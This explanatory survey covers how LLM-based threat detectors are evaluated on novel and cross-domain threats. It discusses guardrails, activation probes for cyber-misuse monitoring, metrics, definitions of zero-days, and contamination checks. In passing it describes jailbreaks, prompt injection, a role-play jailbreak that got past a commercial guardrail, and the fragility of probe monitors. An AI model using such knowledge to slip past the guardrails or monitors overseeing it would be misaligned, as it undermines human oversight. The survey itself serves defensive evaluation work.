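# Zero-shot and cross-domain evaluation of language models on novel threats

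## What is tested, and the terms used

In computer security, a detector is any system that labels an input as a threat or as benign. The input might be part of a system log, a software package or a question typed into a chatbot. Many detectors now use large language models to label inputs, and others screen the requests that users send to a language model. Developers usually prepare a detector using many past cases that people have labelled as threats or benign. Zero-shot evaluation tests a detector that was given no such examples, and cross-domain evaluation tests a detector in a setting other than the one its examples came from.

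Banks, grid operators and AI companies all need to know whether a detector will catch a kind of attack that nobody has labelled yet. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that found requests for help with gambling in its chatbot traffic. Its filter, bought from the security company Sangfor, had let them through. Nothing in the wording looked like an attack, and the filter's training data had no category for such requests.

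Testing for this in advance is difficult because labelled examples of unseen attacks are "scarce by definition" (Zaro, 2026, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*). Once someone has labelled enough cases to run a test, the threat is no longer unlabelled. So every test uses a stand-in. A researcher may remove a familiar kind of attack from the training data, use records from a different network, or simulate an attack that has not happened. Whether the result applies to the attack the bank is worried about depends on how similar that attack is to the stand-in, and nobody can measure that beforehand.

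In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning, so successful elsewhere, was rarely used in working intrusion detection systems. They argued that learning methods are good at finding things that resemble what they have already seen. A shop's recommendation system, for example, has plenty of examples of everything it needs to tell apart. A system that looks for new attacks instead learns from normal traffic and must treat whatever doesn't match as suspect. This is sound only in a "closed world", where the examples cover all normal behaviour, but real network traffic varies enormously even without an attacker. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is better suited to finding variations on known attacks than new kinds of attack. Errors are also more serious in intrusion detection than in a shop, where a poor book recommendation does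 little harm. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can be a disaster.

Language models change this argument without refuting it. When a model is trained on textbooks, incident reports and forum posts about thousands of attacks, there are far more examples for a new attack to resemble. But outsiders can rarely check the training text, so when the model detects an apparently new attack, they may not know whether the text already included it.

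### Three kinds of detector

The simplest test is to give a general-purpose language model some logs and ask what happened. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) did this with five models from 2025 in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. Their logs were operating-system records of which program read, wrote or ran which file and which machines it contacted, taken from 51 attack and benign scenarios. They cut long logs into chunks that fit a model's input limit, and gave the model each chunk with a definition of the task, an explanation of the log format and a request for a verdict with reasons. Every model flagged each of five attacks taken from a large public dataset. GPT-5 also flagged 12 of 145 benign chunks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. Both models are now more than a year old, and newer set-ups give the model more freedom. In *LEGION*,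 Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) give a language-model agent a short alert and let it choose its own queries over the records of a simulated company.

A *guardrail* is a detector that screens the prompts or outputs of a language model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. It describes a checkpoint outside the model that examines the user's prompt or the model's answer and returns a stock refusal if the check fails. The Sangfor filter is a guardrail of this kind. It is a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that produces a verdict, a category of harm and a justification for each conversation. When a new threat gets past it, Sangfor's staff supply at least 30 examples, larger language models expand them into about 4,000 training samples, and a retrained version is ready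 within 16 to 24 hours. A score measured after this retraining is for a threat that the guardrail has already trained on.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters for Beam, a model made by Reflection AI. At each token, the probe updates a running summary of the conversation and produces a harm score between 0 and 1. A score above a set threshold triggers an alert. Probes are attractive because they add little computation; the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains. That paper, which studies Google's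 Gemini models, also found that probes were fragile when the inputs changed, and that those trained on short texts failed on long ones.

The three kinds overlap, since a probe can serve as a guardrail, but they differ in what they need before testing. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. Researchers cannot test such a probe zero-shot, but they can test it on a kind of attack missing from its training data. They can test a prompted model in both ways.

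### Zero-shot, novel and cross-domain

Descriptions of detectors often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the other two: that the detector had no labelled examples (zero-shot), that the threat is new (novel), and that the setting is new (cross-domain).

A zero-shot evaluation can test known threats in a known setting, as *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) did. The study was zero-shot because it used no labelled training data at any stage. One language model turned each short window of log entries into a list of risk scores, and another classified the sequence of scores. The logs came from two public datasets, one of insider theft and sabotage at a simulated company and one of a simulated network intrusion. The researchers chose the risks to fit the threats described in the datasets' documentation,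 which they compare to the knowledge that goes into ordinary detection rules. For the intrusion data, the prompt also listed the addresses of the attackers' command servers.

A model can receive a good deal of labelled knowledge in its prompt even if it was given no labelled training data, so prompts need a close look. Anand and colleagues did no training either, but they revised their prompts after studying false alarms on some of the benchmark's own scenarios. For three of their four tasks, they also added a few examples of the behaviour to look for.

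A threat is novel only relative to a reference set of known threats, such as the detector's training data or the public record, and it can be more or less novel. Zaro's experiment isolates novelty relative to the training data. It uses CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic with several attack families, which are groups of threats that work in the same way, such as port scans or password guessing. Zaro removed one family, retrained each detector on benign traffic and the five remaining families, and counted how much of the missing family it caught. The network, the recording method and the supply of labels (80,000 benign records and up to 15,000 for each remaining family) stayed the same. The detectors were decision-tree ensembles and small neural networks, but the design works for any detector that someone can retrain. Some researchers also call this zero-shot because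 the detector had no labels for the missing family. The stricter sense, no labels for the task at all, is more useful because it distinguishes detectors that had no labels for the task from those that lacked them only for one family.

*AlignSentinel* (2026) tests whether a detector can recognise familiar kinds of prompt injection in new areas of use. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process. The detector was trained on labelled examples from four areas (coding, entertainment, shopping and teaching) and tested on four others (language, messaging, social media and the web). One version made almost no errors, which is good evidence that it had not merely learned the vocabulary of shopping or coding, but does not show whether it would detect an attack that works in a new way.

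Many tests change several things at once. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) trains on one of four datasets and tests on each of the others, because a defender may not know what style of attack to expect. The datasets differ in both their attacks and their texts. This is closer to real life, where a new attack may well arrive in an unfamiliar kind of document, but it makes a low score harder to interpret. Detectors struggled most with the long records of agents at work in one dataset, which suggests that the type of text accounts for at least part of the loss.

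### The metrics, on 100 invented cases

Suppose a detector examines 100 cases, of which 10 are threats.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

*Recall*, also called the true-positive rate or detection rate, is the share of threats that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags (9 of 90, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct (8 of 17, or 47%). A detector can have high recall and low precision, or the reverse. In the simulated investigations of Amouyal and colleagues, the agents' reports contained 82 to 88% of the traces the attacker had left, such as internet addresses, but only 61 to 72% of the traces they listed belonged to the attack.

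*Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 89% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of malicious Windows commands, shows how misleading accuracy can be. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 98.72% accuracy on its validation data but caught only half of the documented commands from Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign. Benign commands outnumbered malicious ones by 15 to 1 in the training data, and labelling every command benign would score about 94% on that mix. The Volt Typhoon commands were also different and harder, so the imbalance may not explain the whole gap.

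*F1* combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.47 \times 0.80}{0.47 + 0.80} \approx 0.59$$

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is close to the lower of the two, so a detector needs both to be high to earn a high F1. However, F1 does not count the 81 benign cases that the detector correctly left alone. Before retraining, the Sangfor guardrail scored an F1 of 52% on the gambling requests and 84% on a new jailbreak that wraps harmful requests in role-play. On the role-play prompts, its recall was 97%, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless prompts. On gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful requests and blocked 18% of the harmless ones.

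The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) uses all four cells of the table. With TP for threats flagged, FN for threats missed, FP for benign cases flagged and TN for benign cases left alone, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

which comes to 630 / 1,127, or about 0.56. A perfect detector scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and one that gives every case the same verdict scores 0 by convention. The intrusion data of Alghamdi and colleagues show why anyone bothers with it. Their best set-up had an F1 of 50.87% there and an MCC of 0.004. It flagged 83.5% of the malicious windows, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 83% of the benign ones. More than a third of the windows in that test were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 53%. Alghamdi and colleagues themselves treat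 the result as no better than chance.

MCC can also reveal the opposite fault, where a model's few alarms are mostly right but it misses most of the attack. On one set of host logs, *HIDBench* (2026) reports a precision of 0.857 but an MCC of only 0.283 for Claude Opus 4.6. Benign cases vastly outnumbered threats in those logs. MCC is then close to the square root of precision times recall, so recall must have been around 9%.

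All of these figures depend on the unit being counted. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of benign conversations in their validation data. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data and flagged 5.44% of benign conversations, so recall is measured over chunks of conversations and the false-positive rate over whole conversations. Anand and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the model flagged any chunk of its log, but counted each flagged benign chunk as a separate false alarm. Under that rule, a model that flags most chunks will have very high recall.

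They also depend on the threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and lowering the score needed for a flag raises recall and the false-positive rate together. The *area under the curve* (AUC or AUROC) summarises performance across every possible threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The 10 threats and 90 benign cases above make 900 pairs; if the threat has the higher score in 828 of them, the AUC is 0.92. The AUC cannot be calculated from the table alone. The table shows that the threat has the higher score in the 648 pairs that match a flagged threat with an unflagged benign case, and the lower score in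 the 18 that match a missed threat with a flagged benign case. It doesn't show which score is higher in the other 234 pairs, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98.

Zaro objects that AUC averages over thresholds that no operator would use. A partial AUC covers only the part of the curve with few false alarms, and using it instead can reverse a ranking. On single requests about cyber attacks, Alfano and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.962, compared with 0.953 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. The partial AUC over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is again 0.5, was 0.867 for the probe and 0.893 for DeepSeek.

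## Deciding what counts as a novel threat

When a developer reports that a detector caught "novel" threats, the word doesn't specify in what way the threats were new or which reference set they were missing from.

A threat can be new in one respect and ordinary in another. In 2021 researchers analyzed FORCEDENTRY, an attack that broke into iPhones through iMessage without the owner touching anything. According to Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, it exploited a classic integer overflow, a flaw in which a number grows too large for the space a program has set aside for it. The technique the attackers used to exploit the flaw was new, and two specialists ranked it among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. A threat can also be new only in its origin. Google has reported the first exploit of an unknown flaw that it believes an attacker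 developed with AI, but the use of AI does not establish whether the exploit works in a new way.

### The reference set

Evaluations use four reference sets.

- The detector's training data matters most to a developer who wants to know whether the detector has learned anything general. If the detector can look things up while it works, the material it searches belongs here too.
- The language model's training text is usually far larger.
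- The public record consists of published incident reports, vulnerability databases and research.
- The defender's own knowledge covers the incidents, rules and expertise that one organisation holds, published or not.

These kinds of novelty overlap, but none contains the others. A security company may train a detector on private incidents that never reached the public record, and a language model trained last year won't have this month's reports in its training data. The gambling requests that got past the Sangfor filter were absent from its training data but already familiar to nearly everyone else.

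Whether an attack counts as novel can depend on whether private knowledge is included, as in a case that Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Look What You Made Us Patch*. Attackers who had already compromised the Chrome browser on an Android phone sent a malicious object, hidden inside a notification, to a privileged system process. The class of flaw and the route of attack "may be new publicly", they write, but Google's analysts had already seen attackers take the same route using other flaws. The route could therefore have been in the training data of a detector that Google trained on its own case files, but probably not in that of a detector trained on published reports.

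### Six degrees of novelty

Once the reference set is fixed, a case can differ from it by a little or a lot.

The smallest degree of novelty is a *new instance* of a known family, such as the same password-stealing code uploaded again under another package name. Catching it shows that a detector does more than check a list of names or file fingerprints, but shows little else.

An *altered variant* is a known threat that someone has changed, often to get it past a defence. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) compares two attacks on a Windows printing component. The later attack differed only in the type number of a message and in where the message stored its values. If a detector catches a variant, this shows that it does not depend on the features the attacker changed, but it may still depend on all the others.

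The effect of altering a threat log depends heavily on the kind of alteration. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models threat logs to analyse, with some of the text altered. Inserting or deleting random characters in 10% of the input reduced performance by less than 5%. Paraphrases that subtly shifted the context reduced it much more. Part of that larger drop may not reflect a weakness in the models, since a log with a different meaning may no longer support the original answer.

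A test with a *new data source* uses a familiar threat in unfamiliar records, such as password guessing logged by another company's firewall. Passing is evidence that the detector did not rely on quirks of the original recordings, such as the order of the fields or one attacker's address.

A *new family* works differently from every family in the reference set. For example, a flood of traffic meant to knock a website offline is a new family to a detector trained only on port scans and password guessing. If the detector catches the flood, it is relying on a feature that the flood shares with those attacks. That feature may be as crude as an unusual number of connections, so catching one new family is weak evidence that the detector will catch another.

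In a *new domain*, the whole setting changes, including what counts as normal. For example, an intruder might use stolen passwords to enter a power company's control system when the detector has only seen office networks. Passing such a test suggests that the detector can recognize the threat without relying on what was normal where it was trained. AlignSentinel tested this degree of novelty by moving from shopping and coding to messaging and the web.

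The last degree, a *new aim or mechanism*, is for threats that fit no existing branch of the classification. Prompt injection had a new mechanism when people first discovered it. Charrier and colleagues point to a possible new aim in a 2025 espionage campaign that used the BRICKSTORM malware. The intruders took technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which they could search for further flaws in the companies' products. Data theft is old, but stealing data to find the next way in may be a newer aim. A pass at this degree would be the most impressive, but it would be a result about a single case, and a detector that flags anything odd could achieve it.

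This order is only a rough guide. Data source and domain describe where a case comes from, while the other four describe the threat itself, so a case can be a new instance in a new domain. Success at a high degree also doesn't guarantee success at a low one. Zaro's *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* distinguishes resisting altered versions of known attacks from recognising unknown families. Each ability needs its own test.

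### IntelGuard's 959 packages

Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, built IntelGuard, a detector for malicious packages in npm and PyPI, the public libraries of JavaScript and Python code. IntelGuard first picks out the parts of a package that do something sensitive, such as contacting a server or running a command. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, summarises what each part does. IntelGuard then searches a collection of malicious code samples and expert explanations, which Guo and colleagues extracted from 4,420 published analyses, and retrieves the most similar samples with the experts' explanations of why they are malicious. The model uses these to judge each part, and IntelGuard classifies the package as malicious if any part is.

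Guo and colleagues collected 959 malicious PyPI packages published after January 2025 to test IntelGuard on unseen threats. The model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, was June 2024. IntelGuard reached 98.31% accuracy and caught 98.75% of the malicious packages, which they interpret as strong generalisation to novel threats.

The dates establish only that each package was new relative to the model's training text and, by Guo and colleagues' account, to the collection that IntelGuard searches. They do not show whether any package worked in a new way, because an attacker can publish old code at any time. Guo and colleagues do not report results by kind of package. A recall of 98.75% on 959 packages means 12 misses. If 1% of the packages had been of a new kind, IntelGuard could have caught or missed all of them and still had the same recall.

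Guo and colleagues report only IntelGuard's score on the 959 later packages. A comparison with an older tool would have helped. GuardDog, a 2022 scanner that uses hand-written rules, caught 82% of the malicious packages in the main PyPI test. A similar score on the later packages would suggest that most of them followed old patterns.

IntelGuard is good at recognizing new copies of documented attacks, as one example shows. A package called anoularjs, whose name imitates the popular AngularJS, contacted an outside address without sending anything sensitive. GPT-4o-mini, working alone, judged it benign. IntelGuard flagged it because its collection described an earlier campaign involving a package called angulerjs, which had used the same address. The connection was useful, but it depended on someone having documented the earlier attack.

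IntelGuard also did well on altered variants. Guo and colleagues ran packages through a tool that renames variables, rearranges the code and encodes its text, and IntelGuard classified the altered packages with 96.50% accuracy, against 52.82% for GPT-4o-mini alone. These results are good evidence that IntelGuard can handle the first two degrees of novelty. The 959 packages were probably mostly new copies of old kinds, since a method that works by resemblance did so well on them, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. To find out, someone would have to sort the packages into families, check each family against the 4,420 analyses, and report recall separately for the families with no precedent.

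### What "zero-day" means

Strictly, a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to do so. *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*, from the news site The Record, gives this definition. Charrier and colleagues define it slightly differently, as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available.

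The two definitions classify a flaw differently when the vendor knows about it but users still have no fix. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) describes one such flaw, in software for ARM's Mali graphics chips. A researcher reported it in July 2022, and ARM released a fix in October. Google found attackers using the flaw in November, but Android did not include the fix until April 2023. Until then, phone owners were as exposed as if the flaw were unknown. Google's analysts call such cases a grey area and have counted some as zero-days in the past.

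Under either definition, "zero-day" describes a flaw, whereas a detector usually analyses behaviour. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw may do familiar things afterwards. According to Charrier and colleagues, attackers exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite in 2025, weeks before a patch existed. Executives at many organisations then received emails alleging the theft of their data, from someone claiming to belong to CL0P, an established extortion brand. A detector trained on older extortion emails could have recognised these without any information about the flaw. Conversely, an attack such as prompt injection can be unfamiliar without relying on an undiscovered flaw.

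Work on detectors often uses "zero-day" more loosely, to mean any attack family missing from the training data, known malware rewritten to slip past a scanner, or a reworded jailbreak. The last two are evasion variants. Defenders may already know the underlying attack, and only the alteration gets it through, so a high score on these "zero-days" shows how well a detector handles altered variants.

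In *CYLENS*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2025) call a threat "zero-day" if it was disclosed in the two months before their evaluation. They tested CyLens, a family of three language models that answer an analyst's questions about a reported threat, such as who is behind it and which systems it affects. The largest model was trained on 271,570 threat reports. They compared about 3,600 zero-day threats with about 26,500 "historical" threats disclosed between 2015 and 2024. The zero-day threats were already public, the test cases came from published reports, and CyLens could retrieve web pages while answering. Liu and colleagues also removed the test threats in both groups from CyLens's specialist training, so for CyLens the groups differed mainly in age and in what its underlying models might already have read.

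The newer threats were not always harder. Five of the eleven models were slightly better at describing the likely impact of newer threats. The smallest CyLens model's score, for instance, rose from 83.75 to 85.26. All eleven were worse at listing the affected systems. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 47.03% to 41.43%, and the largest CyLens model's fell from 95.28% to 90.87%. All eleven were also worse at identifying the attackers' domains and servers, and GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the group responsible fell from 48.33% to 40.31%.

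Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. A new threat often has the same consequences as an older one, so a model can infer them from similar threats. It can't infer the name of a new product, server or piece of malware this way. The scoring probably widened the gap. Liu and colleagues scored impact descriptions by how close their meaning was to a reference text, so a sensible general account of data theft could earn most of the credit, but they scored affected systems and servers item by item.

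### How new the real zero-days were

Even zero-days in the strict sense are often closely related to known flaws. Since 2014, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for undiscovered flaws, has kept a list of zero-days that attackers were caught using. Maddie Stone, a researcher on the team, compared each year's list with earlier flaws, and Stone (2022) did the same for the first half of 2022.

| Period | Zero-days counted | Resemblance to earlier flaws |
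|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 closely related to publicly disclosed flaws |
| 2021 | 58 | All but 2 followed familiar patterns |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | At least 9 were variants of flaws already patched |
| 2022 | 41 | 17 were variants of publicly reported flaws |

The rows measure different things. For 2020 and 2022, the reviews count zero-days closely related to a specific earlier flaw. The 2021 review uses a broader idea of familiarity and separately considers the class of bug, the part of the software under attack, and the method of exploitation. By that standard, only two of the 58 zero-days stood out, both from FORCEDENTRY. One was the iMessage exploit. The other broke out of the phone's protective sandbox using only errors in the program's logic, where attackers usually corrupt its memory. The 2022 review counts 17 of 41 zero-days as related to an earlier flaw. The other 24 had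 no identified link to one, but they were not necessarily new in kind.

Many of the variants existed because earlier repairs were incomplete. Stone found that developers had sometimes blocked the path used in a demonstration attack but left the underlying fault in place, so attackers could reach it another way. In other cases, a later update undid an old fix.

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025. They do not say what share were variants, but they describe the flaws as known and widespread types, with memory errors making up roughly 35%.

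All these proportions have a serious bias. Reviewing the 20 zero-days of 2019, Stone (2020) noted that the list includes only those that were detected, and that familiar kinds may be the easiest to detect. A typical memory error looks much as it did a decade ago, whereas logic errors rarely resemble one another. The yearly shares may therefore overstate how familiar zero-days are, by an amount nobody can calculate. The totals also vary by source. For 2021, Stone's review gives 58, Google's review a year later gives 69, and Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, give 106. The finding that only two were novel is based on the original 58.

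### Splitting and merging categories

Whether a case is novel also depends on how finely someone divides the known threats. Four flaws in JScript, the old scripting engine of Internet Explorer, are a good test case. JScript's garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. In each flaw, the collector failed to keep track of a variable, so a script could keep using memory after the collector had freed it. The same attackers exploited all four flaws between 2018 and 2020.

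Stone shows that the fourth flaw, CVE-2020-0674, differs little from the second, CVE-2019-1367. Both arise while a script is sorting a list. In the earlier flaw, the collector failed to track the general list of values passed to a function. In the later one, it failed to track the same values when the function gave them names. Changing a few references turns one demonstration script into the other.

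| Category used | Earlier members | Status of CVE-2020-0674 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue number | None | New |
| Untracked named value during a sort | None | New |
| Untracked value during a sort | CVE-2019-1367 | Known |
| Untracked JScript variable | All three earlier flaws | Known |
| Memory corruption | Decades of examples | Known |

The choice can greatly change a detector's score. Suppose a developer trains a detector on attacks that use the first three flaws, then tests it on 40 new attacks. Thirty use CVE-2020-0674, and ten use a logic error unlike anything in the training data. The detector catches all 30 of the first group and 2 of the second. If the developer defines novelty by catalogue number, all 40 attacks are novel, and recall on novel threats is 32 out of 40, or 80%. If the developer defines it by class of bug, only the ten logic-error attacks are novel, and the same detections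 give a recall of 2 out of 10, or 20%.

Both schemes are valid, since an administrator deciding which patches to install needs catalogue numbers, and someone asking whether a detector can generalise needs classes. But a developer who chooses the scheme after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the better score. It is safer to fix the categories before the test, preferably using ones set by someone with no stake in the outcome, and to report recall at more than one level.

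### Novelty as a distance

Categories treat novelty as a yes-or-no question, but some researchers measure it on a continuous scale. Two recent papers do this for text written by language models. Neither is about threats, but the method also applies to them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, treat novelty as improbability. They start from a reference distribution, $P_{\text{ref}}$, which specifies how common each question $x$ and each answer $y$ is in some chosen source of text. The novelty of the pair is

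$$s_{\text{ref}}(x,y) = \phi\big(P_{\text{ref}}(x)\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a function that turns low probabilities into scores near 1 and high ones into scores near 0. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Wang and colleagues use a stand-in: the share of four-word sequences in a text that never occur in the Pile, a large public collection of text from 2020.

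A thorough paraphrase defeats this measure, because it shares few word sequences with the original. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, $e$, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of a text $y$ relative to a collection $C$ is its distance from the nearest document $d$ in that collection:

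$$N(y, C) = \min_{d \in C}\big(1 - \cos(e(y), e(d))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a text whose meaning is already in the collection has a novelty of about 0.

How new a threat appears depends heavily on how it is represented, as an example from IntelGuard shows. Guo and colleagues describe a command that downloads a program and runs it, before and after a tool scrambled its variable names. The two versions had a similarity of 0.42 when compared by code and 0.93 when compared by summaries of their behaviour. As distances, these are 0.58, which would make the scrambled version quite new, and 0.07, which would make it barely new. IntelGuard gives the two similarities equal weight, which would put the distance at about 0.33.

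Changing the reference set can also reverse the ranking of two threats by novelty. Suppose many public reports describe fraud A, but it is missing from the detector's training data, while threat B resembles a private incident in that data and nothing in the public record. A is then more novel than B relative to the training data but less novel relative to the public record.

| Reference set | Distance of A | Distance of B | More novel |
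|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's training data | 0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| Public record | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Both together | 0.1 | 0.3 | B |

Adding documents to a reference collection can shorten the distance between a case and its nearest document, but never lengthen it. The distance shrinks a lot for some cases and stays the same for others, so their order by distance changes. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the reference collection as a choice the evaluator must make and state. They suggest, for example, that a benchmark for scientists might use the literature of the relevant field instead of general text.

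Raw distances need calibration too. Davydov and colleagues found that similarity scores vary with a text's length and subject, so they divided each score by the typical score of fresh human writing of the same kind. For malicious packages, an equivalent would be to measure how far new harmless packages lie from the same collection. Without that comparison, a package might look novel only because it is long or does an unusual job.

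A large distance does not mean that a threat works in a new way, since gibberish is also far from everything. It also does not mean that the threat is hard to detect. Wang and colleagues selected the most novel and the most difficult items from a set of 1,000 mathematics problems, and the overlap between the two selections was only 0.07, compared with 0.17 for random selection. On a set of 300 language-exam items, the overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.12 for random selection. A detector's failure on a threat is therefore poor evidence that the threat was new, which fits the mixed results for CyLens.

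Measuring distance also requires a searchable collection. Davydov and colleagues could measure novelty against all of their models' training text because they chose SmolLM and SmolLM2, two small model families whose training text is public. Even then, the index took up about 20 terabytes. An outside evaluator of a closed model can measure how far a threat lies from the public record, or from a detector's training data if the developer shares it, but not from the language model's own training text.

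## Checking that the model has not met the threat before

A language model can get an answer from its training text, which outsiders can rarely search, or from other sources. An evaluator can block the other sources directly and use dates to estimate how much the training text helped.

### Five ways to give away the answer

Public attack datasets come with labels, and people publish worked solutions to security exercises, so a model's training text may contain the answers to a test. One check is to ask the model for details of the test. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) did this in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* for SIABench, a set of incident investigations for language models that they built from training exercises with public write-ups. They gave the models an exercise's name, source website and questions, and asked for details of the scenario. If a model recites the solution, its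 training text contained it. If it doesn't, contamination is still possible, because a text can influence a model's answers even if the model can't reproduce it on request.

Examples in the prompt can also expose the model to the threat before the test. If the prompt includes a labelled attack and the test includes a near copy, the model only has to match the two. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) guarded against this when they tested whether models could find security flaws in code. Each pair in their data held a function before and after its repair, and if they used either version as an example, they removed the whole pair from the test. They also compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from the code, to make sure no example reappeared in the test. Renaming one variable changes a hash completely, so this check can miss near copies, and it is worth also inspecting the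 test cases most similar to each example.

A detector that searches for documents while it works may find a report on the incident in the test, whatever its knowledge cutoff. IntelGuard's collection of malware analyses, for instance, needs its own cutoff date. The evaluator can turn search off or restrict it to documents older than the threat, and should log everything the detector retrieves. Even with search off, a provider might add retrieval without telling users. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Test of Time* by including models with downloadable weights, run by companies other than their developers, and found similar trends. Agents are harder to isolate. The SIABench agent could download and install software during an investigation, so its command history is worth checking for visits to published solutions.

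The evaluator can also leak the answer by writing a list of warning signs from the test set's documentation, as happened in the log study whose prompt named the attackers' servers. Removing every item that came from the documentation and rerunning the test shows how much those items helped. It is better still for someone who has never seen the test data to write the list and finalize it before the test begins.

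Finally, the input may contain the label. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, studied Windows malware using reports from VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files in isolated environments and records what they do. The reports also included verdicts, threat labels and alerts from other security tools. The researchers deleted nine such fields before the test so that a model could not copy them.

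File names and the wording of questions can give less obvious hints. Jajodia and colleagues gave neutral names to files such as "steal.pcap", a recording of network traffic, and reworded questions that assumed too much. One question asked for the address of the PHP file (a type of web page) that the attacker had visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched a copy of the computer's memory for PHP addresses and found one. When the reworded question asked only whether the attacker had visited any file, the model searched for other file types and found no PHP address. One way to check for hints like these is to train a simple classifier on only the parts of the input that should be uninformative, such as file names and field order. If it does better than chance on new cases, those parts contain information about the label.

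### How a dated test works

A dated test compares a model's scores on threats from before and after its knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised a report written after its training data was collected, so a lower score on the later threats may mean that memorisation inflated its score on the earlier ones.

The first step is to establish the model's cutoff date, which is hard because studies can report different dates for the same model. For DeepSeek-R1, Zhang and colleagues list October 2023, while *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists July 2024. A threat published in early 2024 would count as unseen under the first date and possibly seen under the second.

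A single cutoff date may not be enough for this check, because a model can have several partial cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) addresses this problem with a benchmark of models' knowledge of recent events. Developers often train in stages, and a later stage may add recent text on only some subjects. Coverage also tends to be thinner for events just before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A model's training data might therefore cover a famous attack from March but not an obscure one from the previous January.

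An evaluator can guard against prior exposure in two ways. One is to leave a wide margin between the model's training cutoff and the threat's first appearance. Saul and colleagues did this by testing a model with a cutoff of January 2025 on malware first seen in 2026. The other is to use the model's release date, since its original training data can't include anything written later. Lu and Lagaisse chose language models released before May 2025 and tested them on flaws disclosed from 1 May onwards. This second method works only if the developer hasn't updated the model since its release, so the evaluator should use a fixed version.

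Next, the evaluator collects threats that appeared after the model's training cutoff, dating each by its earliest public trace. The official disclosure date can be too late, because a repair may appear in public code before anyone announces the flaw. Newer models also have fewer threats after their cutoff to choose from. Jajodia and colleagues excluded Claude 4.5 Sonnet from their dated test because its cutoff was July 2025 and few later exercises had verified answers. A dated set is also useful only for a limited time, since next year's models may train on it.

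Evaluators must then match the later threats to earlier ones in difficulty. Ideally, both groups come from the same source and have the same mix of threat families, similar amounts of evidence and the same share of benign cases. A reference detector, such as an older model with a cutoff before both groups or a fixed set of rules, can help to check the match. If its score also falls on the later threats, they are probably harder.

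The last step is to compare the two falls. Let $B$ be recall on the threats from before the tested model's cutoff and $A$ recall on those from after it, with $M$ for the tested model and $R$ for the reference detector. A rough estimate of the contribution of contamination is

$$(B_M - A_M) - (B_R - A_R)$$

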